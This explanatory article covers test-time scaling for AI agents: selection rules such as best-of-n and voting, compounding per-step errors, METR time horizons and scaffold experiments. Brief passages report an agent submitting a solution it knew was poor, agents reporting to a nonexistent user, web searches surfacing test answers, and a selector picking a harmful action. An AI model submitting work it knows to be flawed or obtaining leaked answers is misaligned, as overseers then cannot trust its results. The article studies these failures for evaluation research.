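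Soft best-of-n chooses randomly among all the candidates, picking candidate i with probability proportional to e^(λr_i), where r_i is its score. Suppose three candidates score 3.0, 2.5 and 1.0. With λ = 1, their chances are 57%, 35% and 8%. With λ = 4, the top candidate's chance is 88%. A very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and λ = 0 gives a uniformly random choice. Jain and colleagues note that adding random Gumbel noise to every score and then taking the highest is equivalent. They prove that, if the scorer's errors are normally distributed, soft best-of-n keeps the average overrating of the selected reply bounded as n grows. Under ordinary best-of-n, the average overrating has no bound.

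The gains in Khattar and colleagues' robot tests were modest. With 75 candidates, the best settings raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% under one kind of simulator error and from 47.8% to 52.2% under another. With random noise in the predicted positions of objects, the gain was about one percentage point. No single λ was best for both safety and completion under every kind of error. This is about what one should expect, since soft selection gives slightly less weight to every high score, including accurate ones.

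Pessimistic scoring is meant to penalize only suspicious replies. Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical replies. The network predicts poorly on unusual replies, so the selector subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each reply's score. The table gives accuracy at its peak and with 512 candidates. The researchers trained the network only on the grade-school problems.

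| Selection by | Grade-school maths | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty clearly helps. On the two benchmarks it wasn't trained for, however, the selector did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most typical reply. Much of the benefit there came from disregarding the reward model, which was of little use. Choosing the most typical reply also has an obvious drawback, since a brilliant solution may be unusual.

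Majority voting also favours common answers, and Di, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Majority*, combine it with scores. Their method discards every answer that appears rarely among the samples, then picks the highest-scoring of the rest. In the earlier example, an overrated reply makes up about one sample in 100 however large n is, so a frequency threshold removes it. They prove that the method's performance doesn't degrade as the number of samples grows, unlike that of voting or best-of-n alone, and that no method can have a substantially better worst-case guarantee. The method also beat both of them on maths problems. Like any vote, it needs answers that can match, and it doesn't remove mistakes that are both common and overrated.

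No selection rule can fully make up for a bad scorer. Jain and colleagues cite a result of Huang and colleagues showing that the worst-case loss in true quality is at least a quarter of the scorer's typical error times √C, where C measures how rare the desired replies are under the generator. A better selection rule can approach this bound, but lowering it requires a more accurate scorer or a generator that produces good replies more often.

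Parts of an answer are sometimes easier to judge than the whole. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists the separate claims that the candidates make about a medical image and checks the ones that could change the choice. One check can count for some candidates and against others. If 64 candidates represent every combination of six yes-or-no claims, six reliable checks identify the right one, whereas checking whole candidates would take 60 attempts to succeed about 95% of the time. Real candidates seldom fit this pattern, and the method improved selection only where the checks were reliable and the candidates disagreed about something that mattered to the choice.

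The most effective remedy is a checker that hardly ever accepts a wrong answer. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic. Wrong proofs get through only if the checker has a bug, and the remaining risk is that someone has translated the question into formal language incorrectly. With f = 0, the ceiling a/s equals 1 and the success formula becomes

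S_n = 1 − (1 − τp)^n,

which is coverage again, slightly reduced if the checker sometimes rejects or runs out of time on a correct proof.

This matters most for very hard problems. Suppose a generator succeeds once in 10,000 tries. If it writes programs, and the tests accept every correct program but also 1% of the wrong ones, about 99% of the accepted programs will be wrong, however many are sampled. Formal proof checkers accept only correct proofs, so if the generator writes formal proofs, 30,000 tries give a 95% chance of finding a correct one.

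## The mathematics of errors over many steps

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. Suppose a task has T steps, each step goes right with probability p independently of the others, and a single error ruins the run. Then

P(success) = p^T.

If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.99, an agent gets through 10 steps without error 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about four times in 100,000. This compounding is a common explanation for why agents that look competent at each step still fail at long tasks. For example, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to introduce work on agents that operate websites.

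Small improvements in p, the probability that each step succeeds, also compound. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%. An agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 0.69/(1 − p) steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can manage.

This kind of formula works even if errors aren't independent. The exact chance that every step goes right is the chance that the first does, times the chance that the second does given that the first did, and so on. A bad edit may well cause more bad edits, but by then the run has already failed. The assumption that a single error ruins a run is more doubtful.

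### Voting on every step

Suppose the agent samples three answers at each step and takes the majority answer. If each sample is wrong with probability e, independently, at least two are wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³. For e = 0.01 this is about 0.0003, so the chance of getting all 100 steps right rises from 37% to 97%, using three times as many samples.

However, the samples come from one model reading one context, so they tend to share mistakes, as judges do. Suppose that the model always gives the same wrong answer on 0.5% of steps, and that random slips bring the total error rate to 1%. With three votes per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is then 60%, and no number of votes can raise it above 61%. Votes can also scatter over many actions, which is Lee and colleagues' explanation for why voting soon stopped helping their web agents.

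Under the right conditions, though, voting can let a model complete over a million steps without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. If a model got each move right 99% of the time, its chance of getting them all right would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷.

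The system gave each move to a fresh call of the model, with the current position and the strategy in the prompt. It sampled answers until one led the others by k votes, and threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted. It made every move correctly.

The arithmetic behind this is surprisingly favourable. If a sample is right with probability p, and all wrong samples agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins the vote with probability

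1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At p = 0.99, a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million moves, which gives a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle. A lead of four raises the chance to 99% and needs about four samples per move on average. Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by 99, so the required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of moves.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Each position fits in a short prompt, so the model needs no history and its context never fills up. The strategy allows exactly one correct next move, so correct votes match. The researchers also knew in advance how to split the task into small steps of similar difficulty. The model's samples must almost never have shared an error, since a single position where it consistently produced the wrong move more often than the right one would probably have ended the run, whatever the value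 of k.

Repairing the shop's invoice script is different because nobody can list the steps in advance and two good patches seldom match. Lee and colleagues also point out that redundancy on this scale often costs too much to be practical.

### Repairs, uneven steps and permanent damage

Agents can often undo their mistakes, as the one in the shop did when a failing test showed that its first edit was wrong. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors in time, only the others compound:

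P(success) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^T.

If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.99 and the agent repairs each error with probability r = 0.8, the chance of success over 100 steps is 82%, compared with 37% without repair. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a METR paper, gives some evidence that repair matters in practice. It attributes the growing length of tasks that agents can do mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

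Repairing an error takes extra turns and requires some sign that something is wrong, so unnoticed errors still compound. For example, the patch that turned "3,50" into 350 passed every test, and the agent had no sign that it was wrong.

Lee and colleagues note that one poor decision can put a web agent into a state from which it can't recover. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing permanent damage, an agent that repairs every other error succeeds 90% of the time over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. These irreversible errors compound in the same way as errors in the original argument, but at a tenth of the rate.

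Differences in difficulty between the steps of a task lower the success rate for a given average error rate, while differences between tasks raise it. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and the agent gets one of them right half the time and each of the other 99 right about 99.5% of the time. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, but it completes the task only 30% of the time. A selector that always got the hard step right would double this to 61%, so extra samples help much more on that step than on the others.

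Differences in difficulty between tasks raise average success on long tasks. If an agent makes no errors on half of all tasks and makes errors on 2% of steps in the other half, its average success rate over 1,000 steps is 50%, almost entirely from the easy half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar split among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

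The table shows how much these assumptions matter when the average error rate is 1% per step in every row.

| Assumption | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One error ruins the run | 37% | 0.004% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 97% | 74% |
| Majority of three, half of the errors shared | 60% | 0.6% |
| The agent repairs 80% of its errors | 82% | 14% |
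| The agent repairs everything except the 10% of errors that are permanent | 90% | 37% |
| Half of the tasks cause no errors, the other half cause twice as many | 57% | 50% |

The third and last rows are almost equal at 100 steps but differ by a factor of about 80 at 1,000. Success on short tasks is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will do on long ones, unless one knows why it fails.

### A half-life for agents

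Real tasks don't come divided into countable steps, so METR measures their length by how long a skilled person takes to do them. It fits a curve to an agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, rather than how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people when they succeed. METR also leaves out tasks that split into separate pieces. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

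Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If H is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

P(success) = 2^(−t/H).

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with H as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord justifies the formula with the compounding argument, treating a long task as a chain of subtasks that must all succeed. The result doesn't depend on how finely the chain is divided, so an hour's work carries the same risk as six ten-minute pieces.

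The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate q:

H_q = H × ln q / ln 0.5.

The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. When Ord wrote, METR's best agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

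*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Under the constant hazard rate in Ord's model, a 27-hour horizon would imply horizons of 8.7 hours at 80% success, about 4 hours at 90% and 24 minutes at 99%. Nobody has measured these last three figures.

But METR publishes 80% horizons, and in its results up to spring 2026 they are shorter than a constant hazard would imply. The table compares them with the values given by two formulas. The last column uses a curve that falls more gradually, which is explained below.

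| Model | METR's 50% horizon | METR's 80% horizon | 80% under constant hazard | 80% under declining hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min | 1 h 9 min | 32 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min | 2 h 7 min | 1 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 3 h 51 min | 1 h 49 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 1 h 53 min | 53 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | probably at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5 h 9 min | at least 2 h 25 min |

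Ord has since changed position. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. It adds one parameter, k, to the earlier formula:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/H)^k).

The hazard is constant when k = 1 and declines when k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, the value used in the table. For the same 50% horizon, a declining hazard predicts lower success than a constant one on tasks shorter than that horizon and higher success on longer tasks. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the 90% horizon drops from 4 hours to 70 minutes, and the 99% horizon from 24 minutes to under a minute and a half, while the chance of success on a 100-hour task rises from 8% to 22%.

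A declining hazard curve doesn't prove that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. METR's data show which tasks an agent completed, not when during a task it was most likely to fail. Ord pointed out in his first paper that if some tasks are riskier per minute than others, each could have a constant hazard while the average over all of them declines. Among very long tasks, only the easier ones would still have much chance of success. GPT-5's split between tasks it always solved and tasks it always failed fits this explanation.

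Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve. METR (2026) estimated that four in five of its expert guesses about task length are within a factor of four of the true value. Correcting for these errors might cut the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30% and raise 80% horizons by about 20%, though METR considers both figures very uncertain.

Even the 80% horizons in the table depend on the choice of curve, because METR reads them off a fitted curve. A few failures on very easy tasks make that curve shallower. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were better. With other reasonable curves, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%,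 which would bring some models much closer to constant hazard.

At a 99% success rate, the choice of curve matters even more. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, although the two fit the data about equally well. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It explains that measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

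Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. The 24-minute figure from the constant-hazard model falls in this range, where cutting a task to a quarter of its length would make an agent only slightly more reliable.

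The 50% horizons are rough estimates. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite (METR, 2026) take eight hours or more, and METR warned in May that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks.

The growth trend is more robust than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried.

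### When choosing each action helps

Both p^T and the half-life formula treat each step as right or wrong, but many of an agent's choices are neither. For example, opening a file before editing it may improve the odds of success without being necessary. Judging a selector that picks one action per turn therefore requires knowing how much each choice changes the chance of solving the task.

Reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and reward, has a measure for this. Let V(s) be the chance that the generator solves the task from situation s if it carries on alone, and Q(s, a) the chance if it first takes action a and then carries on alone. The advantage of the action is the difference:

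A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

An advantage of 0.1 means that taking this action now, instead of letting the generator pick as usual, raises the chance of success by ten percentage points.

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* proves that a selector does at least as well as the generator alone if the actions it chooses have a non-negative average advantage, in the situations that the new agent actually meets. The paper's version gives later turns slightly less weight, but the idea is easier to follow without this. At the start of a run, the generator's chance of success is V(s₀). Each action the selector chooses changes that chance, on average, by the action's advantage. At the end, the chance has become 1 or 0, because the run has succeeded or failed. Adding up the changes gives

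P(success with the selector) = V(s₀) + the expected sum of the advantages of the chosen actions.

Suppose the generator alone succeeds 40% of the time. If a selector's choices add an average of one percentage point per turn over 20 turns, the new agent succeeds 60% of the time. A selector that picks candidates at random has an average advantage of zero, so the success rate stays at 40%. This version of the theorem allows bad choices as long as good ones outweigh them, whereas the textbook version requires the best action in every situation.

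A selector can look sensible and still fail the condition. Suppose that in the first turn on the invoice script, the generator proposes editing `total()` half the time and opening the helper function half the time. Runs that start with the edit produce a correct fix 50% of the time, and runs that start with the helper do so 80% of the time, so the generator alone succeeds 65% of the time. An engineer adds a selector told to prefer whatever makes the most direct progress, and it always chooses an edit over opening the helper. With four candidates, at least one is an edit 15 times out of 16, so the chosen action has an average advantage of −0.13 and the success rate falls to 52%. With more candidates, it falls further, towards 50%.

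The condition refers to the situations that the new agent meets, because selection changes which situations arise. Suppose a cautious selector always prefers another check to an edit. This may be a good choice on the second turn. But by turn 39 of a 40-turn limit, the agent has checked everything without fixing anything, and another check guarantees failure. The generator alone would rarely have reached that position, so testing the selector on the generator's own runs would probably miss the problem.

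Something similar happens with real selectors. Lee and colleagues found that a language model choosing among proposed actions sometimes overruled a correct consensus and picked a harmful action.

Advantage is also hard to measure. To estimate it directly, researchers must return to the same situation many times, try each action and let the generator finish. This works in a copied code repository but not on a live website, where they can't restore the earlier state. Researchers usually compare complete runs with and without the selector instead, which shows the total effect but not which choices caused it.

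## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

Researchers can measure what an agent's tools and loop contribute by changing the scaffold while keeping the model and tasks fixed. In the simplest version, one model answers the same questions with and without tools. This comparison measures the combined effect of the tools and the loop, because using a tool usually requires a loop in which the model reads the tool's output before continuing.

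### The same model with and without tools

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains several such comparisons. The two are the same model with different levels of safeguards. The maths result is for Mythos 5.1, and the others are for Fable 5.1.

| Task | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Reading specialised charts (Chartography) | 42.6% | 86.2% |
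| Writing code that reproduces a machine part from pictures (BenchCAD, scored from 0 to 1) | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| Research-level mathematics (ArXivMath) | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| Questions about professional PDF documents (GDP.pdf) | 85.4% | 85.1% |

Tools roughly doubled two of the scores and barely changed the other two. On the charts, the model could crop the image and analyse it with code. On the machine parts, it could check its unfinished work visually and correct it, which a single reply doesn't allow. The gain in mathematics was five more correct answers out of 196, from four attempts at each of 49 problems.

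Web access helps when the model lacks a fact. *JFinBench* (2026) gave 12 models a terminal and web access on Japanese financial certification exams, where an agent can, for example, look up the statutes in force on the exam date. All 12 improved, one by 29.9 points. The ranking changed little, and the same three models led with and without tools. Models that know more may also be better at deciding what to look up.

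A web search can also find the test's answers. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web summary of results on the very hard test of that name, lists scores for Claude Mythos Preview of 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution. For the run with tools, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the test. Another Claude model searched the transcripts for copied answers, which were then counted as wrong.

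Tools sometimes make answers worse. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), the model GLM-5.1 answered 656 biomedical research questions with and without tools, and it did at least as well without them on every type of grading criterion. Its score for mentioning the required facts was 40.2 without tools and 32.5 with them. Its score for citing real evidence, where a search should help most, was 19.3 without tools and 17.1 with them. GLM-5.1 was also the benchmark's grader, and it may favour answers that match what it already knows.

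*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found that most smaller open models did worse with tools than when they reasoned without them on questions about tables and mathematics. On these questions, the tools returned values that the model still had to combine. Results also depended more on the wording of the prompt with tools than without them. One model's accuracy in mathematics varied by 36 points across five wordings.

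### ReAct, Triframe and the commercial scaffolds

Once an agent has tools and a loop, engineers can add more structure around each action. METR uses two default scaffolds that differ in exactly this way. ReAct is the plain agent loop, while Triframe goes through four steps for every action:

1. An adviser works out a strategy.
2. Several actors, running in parallel, each propose an action.
3. Several raters, also in parallel, compare all the proposals.
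4. The scaffold executes the top-rated action and discards the others.

The same model plays every role, so Triframe is best-of-n at each turn with the model as its own judge.

Neither scaffold is tuned to a particular company's models, and readers of METR's results often suspect that Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would do much better. Claude Code is a simple loop like Codex, but it can start subagents to search code or plan. Both have much longer prompts and instructions to keep to-do lists, and each company has optimised its agent for its own models.

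In February 2026, METR measured the time horizons of two models, each in two scaffolds. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. To see how much the results depended on chance, it repeated each comparison on many random resamples of the data, a method called bootstrapping. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant.

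Time-horizon estimates are so uncertain that even a fairly large difference can fail to reach significance. METR used the ordinary GPT-5 and thought that GPT-5-Codex, a version trained for coding, might do much better in Codex. It doubted that this would more than double the horizon, though a doubling would matter a great deal to anyone using the agent.

Claude Code's score was still rising as Opus 4.5 approached its limit of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with a limit of 32 million. The time horizon barely changed, so METR ruled out the token limit as an explanation.

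Preliminary data also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. If this result holds, Triframe's extra steps don't help every model. Triframe adds both planning and selection, so these data can't be used to separate their effects. That would take experiments that change only the selection step.

The transcripts show some habits that may come from how people normally use these products. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a report to a nonexistent user, offering, for instance, to commit its changes. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, noticed at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR wondered whether the model was reluctant to uncheck items on its list. In another task, which allowed only a limited number of queries to a function, Opus 4.5 used most of them on a script that didn't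 print the results. METR ran these tests without a human user, who might have caught some of these problems.

*AgencyBench* (2026) found a different result for the same model. Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better in Anthropic's agent kit than in the benchmark's own general scaffold. This test had only 10 scenarios, and the general scaffold may have been weaker than ReAct. GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, which come from other companies, also did better in Anthropic's kit, by 10.6% and 8.6%. The paper suggests that their developers may have trained them to work with it.

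### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

The METR comparison had only one alternative scaffold per model. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in each of three scaffolds, after publishing the predictions and analysis plan. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that call for web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2, with three attempts at each, and completed 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs.

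The first scaffold, ReAct, is the baseline. In the second, a planner writes the next steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater reviews the answer. In the third, the model writes a full plan without using tools, then an executor receives that plan in a fresh prompt.

The table gives accuracy on Level 2. A software defect ended 314 runs, all with Claude models in the second or third scaffold. The accuracy figures exclude those runs, and the last column shows the gap between the best and worst scaffold if the excluded runs count as failures.

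| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor, rater | Planner, then executor | Gap (points) | Gap with defective runs as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22.1 | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 | 5.8 |

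The main result, a 28-point gap for Opus 4.7, is probably too high. Two scaffolds lost runs because Anthropic's published software couldn't read an error code that its service returned for a web page. Many of these runs were already long enough that the scaffold had dropped earlier tool calls from the context. Long runs tend to be hard ones, so leaving them out probably overstates the two scaffolds' scores. Counting them all as failures understates the scores, since some would surely have succeeded. The true gap is likely between 14 and 28 points.

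The unequal tools are a more serious problem. ReAct had a web browser that the model had to operate page by page, while the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. The lower score in Opus's 28-point gap came from ReAct, so the gap may be mostly due to the difference between a browser and a search tool. That difference might also explain why ReAct made 22 tool calls per Level 2 question, compared with about 9 and 6 in the other scaffolds.

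Starace acknowledges this and notes that only the second and third scaffolds can be compared cleanly, because they had identical tools. Their scores differ by just over 1 point for Opus, about 3 for Sonnet, 4 for GPT-5.5 and 11 for Gemini, which did better with the plain plan. Haiku, the weakest model, scored 26 points higher with the rater than without it. One explanation is that a weak model often writes a bad plan or a badly formatted answer, and a second look gives it a chance to fix either.

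All five models ran with reasoning switched off. The published plan called for it to be on, but this changed after pilot runs showed that reasoning costs were unpredictable. A separate planning step may therefore have replaced some of the reasoning these models normally do before acting. If so, it would help less in ordinary use, when reasoning is on.

The study doesn't test selection, because its second scaffold never has two candidates to compare. The scaffold's rater checks the latest answer and either accepts it or sends it back with a reason, and the planner then revises the plan. Starace's plan for the study called this scaffold "triframe-style", but the final paper renamed it because the design differs too much from METR's.

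The results contradicted one of Starace's predictions, that planning first would help most on questions with attached files. Only one of the ten combinations of model and level fitted this, and that result disappeared when the defective runs were excluded. However, there were only 16 such questions, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 had already answered all the Level 2 ones correctly with ReAct.

The choice of scaffold also changed the cost. Gemini with a planner and an executor had the highest accuracy on Level 2 and the lowest cost, at about $0.23 per correct answer. Sonnet with a rater was the most expensive combination, at $1.20 per correct answer, partly because that figure includes the cost of runs that the defect ended.

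### Do better models need less scaffolding?

Results like METR's suggest that scaffolds matter less as models improve. A model that already plans and checks its work gains little from a scaffold that prompts it to do so. METR also found no major improvement from Claude Code or Codex in its earlier tests, and it expects a modest difference for other recent models.

Starace had predicted the same trend but concluded that the data contradicted it, because Opus, the most capable Claude model in the study, had the largest gap on Level 2. But that gap depends on the ReAct runs with the different tools. With equal tools, the weakest model has the largest gap, as the prediction implied. Gemini's 11-point gap doesn't fit the pattern, and five models are too few to show whether the trend holds.

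The opposing view is that a benchmark score always measures a model and its scaffold together. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined the public leaderboard of SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software issues. When a model appeared with several scaffolds, its best and worst scores were typically 15.6 points apart. Repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold typically differed by 5.4 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, appeared in nine scaffolds and solved between 34% and 63% of the issues. But the leaderboard isn't a controlled experiment, because different teams submitted entries at different times. A model with nine entries will also show a wider range than one with two, even if the scaffolds are equally good.

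Small experiments can mislead in the same direction. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on τ-bench's customer-service tasks and found that changing the scaffold shifted GPT-4o's score by up to 27 points. Each score came from one attempt at each of 15 tasks, so 27 points is a difference of four tasks.

Two scaffolds may not be equivalent even when a model scores the same in both. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the computations behind scientific papers, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two scaffolds, but *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Chance could explain most of this, since two independent runs would differ on about 11 tasks if every task had an 82.1% chance of success in each scaffold. Opus 4.5 also read files as images at a rate of 62% in one scaffold and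 3% in Claude Code, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

The best evidence that scaffolds still matter for very strong models comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. A second harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long histories. The table compares the two at the same reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

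| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The second harness also cost less at every setting, and it used 49% fewer tokens on games that both harnesses solved. Astra could play the games, but in the standard harness it had to work from its own notes, which were apparently not good enough at low effort.

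The METR and ARC Prize results are compatible because they tested different kinds of change to the scaffold. METR mostly compared ways of organising the work, such as planning steps, to-do lists and raters, and a capable model can do much of that unprompted. ARC Prize changed which information reached the model. A better model can't reason from something the scaffold has deleted, although it may write better notes about it. It also can't see a finished machine part without a way to render it. On BenchCAD, the better model gained more from tools, which added 0.30 to the score of Claude Fable 5 and 0.41 to that of its successor, Fable 5.1.

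Some differences between scaffolds come from the test itself. Anthropic reports that the choice of scaffold mattered less on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, after its makers raised the time limits and gave a few tasks more memory and computing power. Some scaffolds had presumably scored better partly because they used less memory or finished sooner.

Added structure can also save time without making the final answer much better. When Anthropic had Fable 5.1 rebuild programs from their compiled versions, a team of five agents reached an average score of 0.6 in half the time one agent took, but used more tokens. A different arrangement, in which a lead agent started helpers as it needed them, got the highest final score.

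*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that a new scaffold shifts models' scores but roughly preserves their order, and argues that a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model past a much stronger one. How well the order holds depends on the benchmark. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a measure of agreement between the model rankings from different scaffolds was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of using websites. The second figure is very uncertain, with an interval from almost zero to 0.58. The paper recommends comparing models in several scaffolds. A company choosing an agent to deploy can simply test the exact combination of model and scaffold it plans to use.

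## Experiments on choosing each action before it is executed

Unlike METR's comparisons with Triframe, several experiments from 2026 change only the selection step. The generator, the tools and the loop stay the same, and each turn goes like this:

1. The scaffold sends the history so far to the generator and samples N candidate actions, each drawn independently.
2. A selector reads the history and the candidates and picks one.
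3. The scaffold executes that action, adds it and its result to the history, and discards the other candidates.
4. The next turn starts from the longer history, with N new candidates.

With N = 1, this is the plain agent loop.

The agent needs only one copy of its environment, but the selector has to judge each action without seeing its result.

### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise comparison

A pointwise selector scores each candidate separately, and the highest score wins. A pairwise selector reads two candidates at a time and says which is better, and the candidate with the best record wins. A listwise selector reads all the candidates at once and names one. The number of calls to the selector differs a lot:

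| Method | Calls for N candidates | For 8 candidates | Over a 20-turn run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listwise | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Pointwise | N | 8 | 160 |
| Pairwise, every pair | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 560 |

Pointwise scores have to be comparable across separate calls, which is difficult when one candidate reads a log and another rewrites a file. The selector might give both a 7 out of 10. In a pairwise call, it can concentrate on the difference between two actions, while a listwise selector has to weigh all eight candidates in a single reply.

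*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested all three methods, using a shortened tournament for the pairwise one. The tournament arranges the eight candidates in a random circle and compares neighbours. The four with the best results then face every other candidate, skipping pairs that have already met. A win counts for more when the selector gives the two actions very different scores. The tournament takes 22 to 25 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. The reduction would be larger with 32 candidates, which would need at most 150 comparisons instead of 496.

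### One agent, several judges

Kang and colleagues used TMAX-9B, a small open model trained for command-line work, as the generator in most of their experiments. They ran each configuration three times on 98 tasks from the TerminalBench-Lite benchmark. The plain agent solved 50.0% of the tasks. The table shows the results when different selectors chose its actions. GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model from OpenAI.

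| Selector | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None: execute the first candidate in a valid format | not reported | 49.7% |
| TMAX-9B, listwise | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B, pointwise | 52.7% | 52.4% |
| TMAX-9B, pairwise | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B trained to imitate GPT-5.6 Sol, pairwise | 55.4% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, listwise | 64.6% | 68.0% |

In the first row, sampling eight actions and filtering out the malformed ones did not raise the score, so any gain in the other rows has to come from the selector's judgement. When TMAX-9B chose from a list of its own actions, increasing the number of candidates from four to eight added less than two points. But its candidates must have included many good actions, since the same generator reached 68.0% when GPT-5.6 Sol chose among them.

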